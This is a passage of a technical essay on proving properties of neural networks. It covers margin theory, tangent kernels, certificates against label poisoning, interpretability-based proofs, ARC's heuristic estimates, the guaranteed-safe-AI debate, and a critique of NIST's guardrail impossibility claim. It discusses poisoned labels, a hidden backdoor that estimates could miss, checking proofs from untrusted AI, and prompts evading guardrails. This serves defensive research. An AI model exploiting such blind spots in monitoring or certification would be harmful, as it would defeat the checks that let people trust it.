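For MNIST images, d = 784, and the two lengths in the last column are 14 and about 2.8. In the second network, each training example lies on the boundary where the other units turn on. If we take a positive example and add 4/√d to every coordinate that belongs to a negative example, all d/2 negative units turn on slightly. Each contributes −4/d, for a total of −2, so the output drops from 1 to −1. The negative biases in the first network prevent this, but they make the weight vector longer, so maximizing the normalized margin favors the second network.

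The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width whose training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. It proves that, at any stationary point of the margin problem, a single small change to the input, added or subtracted according to the label, reverses the network's answer on every training example. The change depends only on the training data. The theorem allows at most about d/3 training examples, where d is the input dimension, and fewer if the inputs are less perpendicular. In experiments on random data with far more examples than dimensions, the same kind of change still reversed the answer on at least 92% of the training examples.

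Lyu and Li's observation that longer training improved robustness is consistent with this. A larger margin can improve the robustness that a Lipschitz bound guarantees without producing the most robust network available.

### How rounding ends the process

Convergence to the largest margin takes infinitely many steps and infinitely large weights, but on a computer, rounding stops progress much earlier. For example, with a single weight w, one training example x = 1 with label +1, the loss e^(−w) and a step size of 1, each step adds e^(−w) to w. In exact arithmetic, w grows forever, roughly as ln t after t steps. But 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are 2⁻²⁰ apart, so once w exceeds 21·ln 2, or about 14.6, the step is less than half this spacing and the sum rounds back to w. At that point, after about two million steps, w stops changing.

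A larger step size postpones this, but the loss eventually rounds to zero. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so e⁻ᵐ rounds to 0 when m is greater than 150·ln 2, or about 104. Once every training example has passed that margin, the gradient is zero and no step size has any effect. In the example with three training points, the direction would still be about 0.06 degrees from the hard-margin solution. This error is very small, but it can be larger for data on which the direction converges more slowly.

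Lyu and Li's final loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² is too small for a 64-bit floating-point number to represent. They reached it using two techniques that ordinary training doesn't use. They stored the logarithm of an estimate of the loss and calculated only the ratio of the loss to that estimate, and they increased the step size as the loss fell.

### Attention layers

The theorem for homogeneous networks does not cover transformers, because their attention layers use softmax. An attention layer gives each token a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' values with these weights. For one token to get all the weight, its score would have to exceed the others by an infinite amount, so training can again push the parameters towards infinity.

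In 2023 Davoud Ataee Tarzanagh and colleagues found the corresponding margin problem. Let W be the matrix that produces the scores, so that token j receives the score xⱼᵀWq, where q is the vector of the token making the comparison. If token s is the one to select, the problem is

minimize ‖W‖  subject to  (xₛ − xⱼ)ᵀWq ≥ 1 for every other token j

with such constraints for every training sequence. This is a hard-margin support vector machine that separates the selected tokens from the rest. They prove that gradient descent can converge to its direction for a single attention layer followed by a fixed linear output. The selected tokens may be only locally the best choice, and convergence to the best choice requires further conditions on the data or the starting weights. A full transformer has many attention layers, trained together with the layers between them, and the theorem does not cover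 this.

### The tangent kernel

A different approach avoids the non-convex problem by assuming that the weights hardly move. Let w₀ be the starting weights and ∇N(x) the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight, taken at w₀. For weights w close to w₀,

N_w(x) ≈ N_w₀(x) + ∇N(x)·(w − w₀)

The right-hand side is not linear in the input x, but it is linear in the weights. Training it is therefore like training a linear classifier on the vectors φ(x) = ∇N(x), and the corresponding kernel is

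k(x, z) = ∇N(x)·∇N(z)

Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced its limit for infinitely wide networks in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel.

A small calculation shows why width makes the approximation accurate. Take a network with one input, m hidden units that pass their numbers on unchanged, and

N(x) = (1/√m)·Σ uⱼvⱼx

where each uⱼ and vⱼ starts at +1 or −1 at random. Its tangent kernel is (1/m)·Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²)·xz, or 2xz at the start. To raise the output at x = 1 by 1, the linear approximation tells us to add vⱼ/(2√m) to uⱼ and uⱼ/(2√m) to vⱼ. If the output was a before this step, it becomes exactly

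a + 1 + a/(4m)

and the factor 2 in the kernel changes by (4a + 1)/(2m). Suppose that a = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by 0.005 and the kernel changes by about one part in 8,000. With only four units, the kernel changes by almost a third.

For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kernel has an explicit formula. If two inputs in d dimensions both have length √d and the angle between them is θ, it is

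k = cos θ·(π − θ)/π + sin θ/(2π)

It equals 1 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

### Wide networks as support vector machines

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, connected this kernel to the soft-margin machine. They train the network to minimize

½‖W‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢN(xᵢ))

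where W contains only the weights of the last layer. Under gradient flow, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

−N(x) + C·Σ yᵢk(x, xᵢ)

where the sum includes only training examples with a margin below 1. The first term comes from the penalty on the last layer, since the output is proportional to W. A soft-margin machine with kernel k follows the same equation. If both start with the same outputs and the kernel never changes, they stay equal throughout training and reach the same solution.

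The kernel stays constant only in the limit of infinite width, with weights scaled as in the small example. For a network of width m, Chen and colleagues bound the difference in output by a quantity proportional to R^(3h+1)·ln m/√m, where h is the number of hidden layers and R is the limit on how far the weights move. At a width of one million, ln m/√m is about 0.014, but with two hidden layers and R = 3, the other factor is 2,187, and further constants are unknown. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions, although the experiments use ReLU. In one experiment on 128 images of the digits 0 and 1, the outputs of a network of width 10,000 closely followed those of the kernel machine.

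One use of this equivalence is to prove robustness. Chen and colleagues first applied interval propagation to two-layer ReLU networks that distinguish 0 from 1. They then bounded each kernel value in the equivalent support vector machine and added up the bounds. The table shows the average change per pixel that they could certify for 100 test images:

| Hidden units | Certified change per pixel |
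|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0074 |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 |
| Infinitely many (support vector machine) | 0.0081 |

All five classifiers were 99.95% accurate. The certificates for the finite networks shrink because interval propagation adds the worst cases of all m units, each with a weight of about 1/√m, so the total grows as √m. In the network itself, most of the units' contributions cancel.

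The last certificate is valid for the support vector machine, which can run as an ordinary program with one term per training example. It doesn't certify the million-unit network, because nobody has calculated a useful bound on the difference between the two.

### Certificates against poisoned labels

The robustness proofs so far consider changes to the input of a finished network. An attacker might instead change the training data, which is called data poisoning. In the simplest case, the attacker flips some of the training labels. The specification then ranges over training runs:

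for every set of labels that differs from the original in at most r places: the network trained on it gives the test input the same class

Checking this directly would mean training a network for every possible set of flips, which is 21,700 training runs for 20 labels and up to five flips. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, avoid this by replacing the network with its equivalent support vector machine. They study graph neural networks for tasks such as classifying papers that cite one another.

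When C is very small, we can do the calculation by hand because every multiplier αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels are. The score of a test item is then C·Σyᵢk(x, xᵢ), so flipping one label reverses the sign of one term. If the terms are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.9. Flipping the first label lowers it to −0.1, so a single flip is enough to change the prediction.

In general the multipliers change with the labels, and Sabanayagam and colleagues proceed as follows:

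1. Replace the instruction "train on these labels" with the optimality conditions of the support vector machine. These conditions hold exactly when the multipliers are optimal.
2. Treat the labels as unknowns that must be +1 or −1, with a limit on how many may differ from the original ones.
3. Turn each product of a label and a multiplier into linear inequalities. For z = yα with α between 0 and C, these are −α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α. If y = 1 they force z = α, and if y = −1 they force z = −α.
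4. Ask a mixed-integer solver for the labels that move the test item's score furthest towards the other class.

None of these steps loses precision, so the method either proves that a prediction is safe or finds labels that change it. Sabanayagam and colleagues describe it as the first exact certificate against poisoning for neural networks. The method works for a support vector machine with any kernel.

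One data set, a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML, has 1,245 papers, 20 of them labeled for training. For 79.1% of test papers, the method certified that the best graph network would still classify the paper correctly with one training label flipped. For a network that ignores citations, the figure was 22.7%. With four labels flipped, the method could not certify any prediction individually.

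A real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all test items at once. For this harder attack problem, the method calculates the largest number of predictions that can change together. The table gives the share of 50 test papers whose predictions must survive, for a standard graph convolutional network:

| Flipped labels, out of 20 | Predictions that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
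| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.6% |
| 5 | 43.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% |
| 10 | 8.4% |

Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other data sets and do not know what causes them.

All these results are for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network, the theory guarantees only that the difference becomes small once the network is wide enough, and Sabanayagam and colleagues call calculating the constants an open problem. Solver time is another limit. Certifying one prediction takes seconds to minutes, but the calculation for all 50 papers took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

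*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that the exact method is practical only for two-class tasks with 20 to 40 labels. Its own method partitions the labels and handles much larger graphs. Partitioning usually means splitting the training data into groups, training a separate classifier on each group and taking a vote. Each flipped label can change only one vote. If 35 of 50 classifiers choose one class and 15 the other, nine flips can reduce the lead to 26 against 24 but cannot reverse it. This argument needs no kernel and works for networks of any width, as long as training on an unchanged group always produces the same classifier. However, each classifier learns from less data, and the guarantee covers the vote instead of a single network.

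### Networks whose features change

In the kernel limit, training leaves the vectors ∇N(x) at their random initial values. An ordinary network also adjusts its hidden layers to respond to features useful for the task. Whether this happens depends on how the output is scaled as well as on the network's width. If we divide the output of the small example by m instead of √m, each weight must move by about ½ to raise the output by 1, however many units there are. The kernel then changes substantially even in an infinitely wide network.

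A trained network can need far fewer examples than the kernel method. Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates and the label depends only on whether the first two have the same sign. The tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all 499,500 pairs of coordinates alike. A network can learn to ignore the other 998 coordinates. For a distribution of this kind in d dimensions, Colin Wei and colleagues proved that the kernel method needs on the order of d² examples, while a network whose weights minimize the regularized loss needs only about d.

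Lyu and Li's theorem connects the two approaches while allowing features to change. It implies that the limiting direction of a homogeneous network is the hard-margin solution for the network's own tangent kernel, calculated at that limit, so in this sense the network ends up as a support vector machine. But the kernel is learned from the training data, and the error bounds for support vector machines apply to a kernel chosen in advance. A bound for the network would also have to account for the choice of kernel, which depends on all the weights.

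Some theorems prove more in special cases. In 2020 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved a stronger result for infinitely wide two-layer networks, scaled so that features can change. If gradient flow converges from a suitable start, it reaches the largest possible margin, not just a stationary point. In 2025 Yuhang Cai and colleagues extended Lyu and Li's result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including some with connections that skip layers. Their theorem still assumes that the training loss is already small, and it guarantees only a stationary point.

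Telgarsky observed in 2021 that theory describes networks either very close to their starting weights or very late in training, while networks used in practice seem to lie in between. Newer results extend the late-training theory to more kinds of networks, but they do not describe a network trained for an ordinary number of steps.

### Which theorems carry over

The table compares the main results for support vector machines with their closest counterparts for deep networks. The last column gives the assumption that ordinary deep networks do not meet, or that nobody has shown they meet.

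| Result | Support vector machines | Deep networks | Missing assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finds the best weights | Proved, and anyone can check a particular run | No general guarantee | A convex training problem |
| Gradient descent finds the largest margin | Proved in the limit for linear classifiers on separable data | Proved only up to a stationary point, for homogeneous and some similar networks | Every stationary point is optimal |
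| A large margin limits the error on new data | Proved, with useful values when the margin is large | Proved, but the bound is usually vacuous | Small weight norms relative to the margin |
| Few support vectors mean a low expected error | Proved | A weaker version, with an extra factor for the number of units | Training finds the largest margin over path products |
| A large margin means robustness | Exact for linear classifiers | False for some two-layer networks | A score that is linear in the input |
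| Training is equivalent to a convex problem with a fixed kernel | True by construction | Proved for infinite width with suitable scaling | Features that stay fixed during training |
| Exact certificates against flipped labels | Proved for any kernel, practical for a few dozen labels | Exact only at infinite width | A computable bound on the effect of finite width |

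## Size and specification as obstacles to proof

Continuous weights and floating-point arithmetic make proofs harder but not impossible. For large networks, two other obstacles matter more. The bounds a verifier can calculate tend to become too loose to be useful as networks grow, and nobody knows how to precisely specify what people most want to prove about a powerful AI system.

### Bounds that are true but useless

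We can always calculate some bound for a feedforward network on a bounded set of inputs, but it may be too loose to be useful. Suppose each of 100 layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the winning score leads by 10, this bound guarantees the same answer within a distance of about 10⁻²⁹. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so for an image with ordinary pixel values, the guarantee covers only the image itself, which we could check by running the network once.

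How large a network we can prove something about depends on the property. The statistical guarantee for compressed updates to Qwen3.5-4B covers a language model with four billion parameters, but it doesn't rule out any particular bad answer. The transformers used to test local properties in the 2025 verification competition were more than 50,000 times smaller, and many of their instances remained unsolved.

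### Proofs based on an explanation

A verifier usually treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of trained weights to find the algorithm they carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to shorten proofs by first finding that algorithm.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they were correct on 99.92% of all inputs. The theorem to prove is a lower bound on this accuracy. Unlike local robustness, it covers every input the network can receive, and the task has an exact definition, so the specification is not a problem.

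There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or 16,777,216, so a computer can try them all. To improve on this, Gross and colleagues examined one network closely and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention layer gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The layer then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights.

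This explanation makes most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. For the input (5, 9, 60, 20) and a wrong answer such as 59, each of the four numbers adds a term to the lead of 59 over 60, and attention multiplies each term by a positive weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights does not change the sign of the lead, so we can ignore that step and look only at the sum of the weighted terms. The sum for (5, 9, 60, 20) is the average of the sums for (5, 5, 60, 20) and (9, 9, 60, 20). If 59 scores below 60 on both of those inputs, it also scores below 60 on the original one. The order of the numbers has a small effect, which the proof replaces with its worst case.

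It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of such combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations by replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations and assuming the worst about the difference. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

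| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the matrices | 2²¹, about 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The difference in length would be far greater for longer inputs, since even 20 numbers allow about 10³⁶ inputs. But the guarantee falls to 61% while the networks remain almost perfectly accurate, so most of the loss comes from the proof.

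The loss comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small parts of the network that their explanation doesn't cover. In the matrix that determines attention, one simple pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest of the matrix hardly affects the network's answers, but a proof that doesn't examine it in detail has to assume that its effects add up in the most harmful way. With a cruder bound on such remainders, one of the shorter proofs guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs (0.0003%). These networks have one layer, and the worst cases would compound in a deep network.

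Researchers can also use the experiment to test explanations of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed bound. An explanation that matches the network well should yield a tight bound from a short proof, while one that only sounds convincing should not.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, supported this work but concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions that play no role in what the network does. Suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 are added together. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for a total as large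 as 100, but if their signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 1.

Proving that the signs are unrelated is the hard part. Mathematicians often cannot prove that something lacks structure, even when nobody doubts it. Each digit seems to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, for example, but no one has proved it. ARC therefore proposes assuming no structure except where someone has pointed it out, and calculating a best estimate on that basis. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong if someone finds more structure.

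ARC estimated the accuracy of the networks that find the largest of four numbers by roughly following the proof with three-number combinations, but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

To measure how good an explanation is, ARC counts the bits of surprise that remain. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs:

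| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The last explanation is a proof, because any statement joined by "or" to its negation is true. The two before it are not proofs, but they still earn credit in the accounting for what they explain.

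In 2025 the group settled on a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a second program can recognize catastrophic outputs, and we want to know how often a network produces them. Random testing is impractical if they are very rare. But suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate the three probabilities with roughly three million samples, whereas testing for catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸.

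ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the algorithm should achieve a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what averaging 1/ε² runs on random inputs would give. The algorithm has to answer questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

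By 2025 ARC had such an algorithm for estimating how much space lies on the chosen side of every hyperplane in a large random set. It had extended the method to other problems, including random logical formulas, and was also working on random networks and trained networks with two layers. All of these problems are much simpler than analyzing a language model.

A heuristic estimate also protects less well than a proof against a hostile supplier. For the digit classifier with a backdoor in its top left pixel, an estimate that assumes there is no hidden structure would miss the backdoor unless the explanation included it, and the supplier has a strong incentive to hide it. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, so that it includes whatever structure training puts into the network, but that requires access to the training run.

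### The prediction for 2040

In 2021, Hatfield-Dodds based his bet about GPT-3 and the year 2040 on a broader prediction that rigorous proofs of even trivial global bounds on large learned models would remain infeasible. He expected any proof system that could handle such a model at all to give bounds of minus infinity to plus infinity.

Taken literally, the part about trivial bounds is too pessimistic. Before GPT-3 scores the possible next tokens, it normalizes its last hidden vector by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. A normalized vector with d entries is never longer than √d, whatever the prompt. The model then multiplies each entry by a trained factor, adds a trained bias and takes the dot product with one vector per token. If g is the vector of factors, b the bias, and uᵢ and uⱼ the vectors for two tokens, the difference between their scores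 is at most

√d · ‖g ⊙ (uᵢ − uⱼ)‖ + |b·(uᵢ − uⱼ)|

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This bound is finite, and calculating it requires only the weights after the last hidden layer.

In GPT-3, d is 12,288 and √d is about 111. If, for illustration, the length in the formula were 1 for every pair of tokens and the bias were zero, no score could exceed another by more than 111. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token would have a probability of at least about 10⁻⁵³ after any prompt. This bound can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, because e⁻¹¹¹ rounds to zero.

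Such a bound has no practical value, and it does not refute the more serious part of the prediction. Hatfield-Dodds asked how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. The formula shows only that any probability must change by less than 1. A useful bound would require tracking the change through all 96 layers, where worst-case bounds compound. No existing method comes close to doing this for every prompt.

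### What the theorem should say

Even a verifier that could handle any network would need a specification. We can define "the largest of four numbers" in one line, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmless" or "aligned". In his 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds distinguished the properties people care about, a specification that describes what the system does, the program that does it, and the real world. A proof can show that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures those properties or that the real world behaves as the specification assumes.

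He had made a similar point in 2021, that a theorem is about objects inside a proof system, while a human being is physically a huge collection of atoms that no proof system can pick out. The same applies to hardware. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip.

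A specification for a language model refers only to its input and output text. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, for an academic explanation or for help with a crime. The text may be identical in all three cases, so no condition on the text alone can distinguish them. Forbidding any answer that would help a criminal would require a formal definition of what helps a criminal.

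Another participant in the 2021 discussion replied that Hatfield-Dodds was attacking the wrong kind of theorem, because nobody would try to prove statements about a specific set of images. In this participant's view, researchers would first develop a theory from general assumptions, such as that people are approximately rational in some defined sense and that the world follows simple laws. They would then combine the theory with experiments, design systems that deviate from it only within known limits, and only then verify and test those systems. Once people could at least state the right theorem, they might ask the AI to prove it.

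Hatfield-Dodds agreed that being able to state theorems about such systems is necessary, but thought this was far from sufficient. He doubted that anyone could formalize realistic assumptions about biased humans, or that a safety proof about a simplified model would reliably apply to a large network. Both sides agreed that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, but they disagreed about how good those assumptions could become.

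### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. The closed-loop proofs about VerticalCAS already have this form, with the aircraft's equations of motion as the world model.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate enough. VerticalCAS supports his point, because at one rate of descent the result depends on how the pilot responds, and computation cannot determine what real pilots will do. He would rather researchers directly study what could go wrong and why.

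Hatfield-Dodds's most extreme example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of our genetic material does.

A weaker version of the proposal avoids some of these objections. The participant in the 2021 discussion suggested requiring an untrusted AI to submit a proof with each plan and having a small trusted program check the proof before anyone carried out the plan. The size of the network then doesn't matter, because nobody has to prove anything about its weights. The method still needs a reliable world model for the field the plan belongs to. Medicine and politics rarely have one, but software often does, because the world being modeled is a processor with a published instruction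 set.

### Machine-written proofs about software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

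The specification came from existing fuzz tests, which pass inputs to a library and fail if the program crashes. The team replaced "does not crash on the inputs we tried" with a statement about every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the program exits normally, without memory errors or failed assertions. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. Claude also patched bugs that the work uncovered.

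The theorems assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries give correct results, so a decoder that produced the same gray image for every photograph without crashing would satisfy them.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved more demanding properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents at Google wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. Cryptographers have spent decades defining properties like forward secrecy, and no comparable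 definitions exist for the behavior of a chatbot.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modeling become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their example is fair. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had an AI model formalize a piece of software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not prove the software correct.

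### What cheap proofs change for neural networks

Easily produced proofs of code help most with the ordinary software around a network, such as verifiers, certificate checkers, compilers and GPU programs, because each has a fairly clear specification. A verifier's specification, for example, is soundness. AI-written proofs could remove many of the errors that have led verifiers to report false results.

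They help much less with the weights. A programmer, human or AI, writes each function for a reason, and a proof can follow that reason. For example, a proof that a loop stays inside an array can rely on the line of code that checks the index. Training leaves no record of why the weights have the values they do. An AI could search for explanations like those of Gross and colleagues much faster than people can, which may be the most important use for networks of proofs that take little effort to produce. But if the short proofs of a property all give bounds that are too loose, a better prover cannot tighten them without finding structure that people have missed, and ARC's argument suggests that much of what remains has no structure to find.

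AI could also write verified programs to use in place of networks. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects people to keep using networks for the tasks machine learning does best, because explicit programs would perform worse at them. He also doubts that AI limited to being a tool would remain one, because anyone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

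### Does the NIST proof rule this out?

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every adaptive adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The result does not rule out the kind of verification described here.

Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and a policy that blocks infinitely many of them. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so for any number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is true for some blocked prompt x. If a checker could confirm a proof of this statement for a very large n, a short program could search all prompts and proofs until it found a proof the checker accepts, and then output the prompt in that proof. This program would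 be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So some true statements of this form have no proof that the checker accepts.

This argument is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful or gets past a filter, and it considers only prompts that the policy blocks. Vassilev's theorem also applies to a filter that blocks all prompts, even though it is easy to prove that no attack can succeed against that filter. The theorem therefore does not establish his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade every policy.

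Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The proof again lets n grow, but once n is slightly larger than the longest prompt, a program can contain the prompt and print it, so the statement is false for every prompt. He counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although a checker that cannot prove a false statement is working correctly. For smaller n, the argument may still yield a true statement that cannot be proved, but that statement also concerns only the length of programs.

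A fixed network with bounded input and output has finitely many possible prompts and answers. If we also fix its arithmetic and any random numbers it uses, any precisely defined property of its answers is decidable, because we could in principle run the network on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a limit of a million tokens per prompt, there are about 10^4,700,000 prompts of the maximum length. Vassilev rightly says that nobody could test them all, but this obstacle comes from the number of prompts, not from Gödel's theorem.

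His practical advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails is sensible anyway. Developers write guardrails without a precise definition of a harmful request, so they should expect to find cases they have missed.
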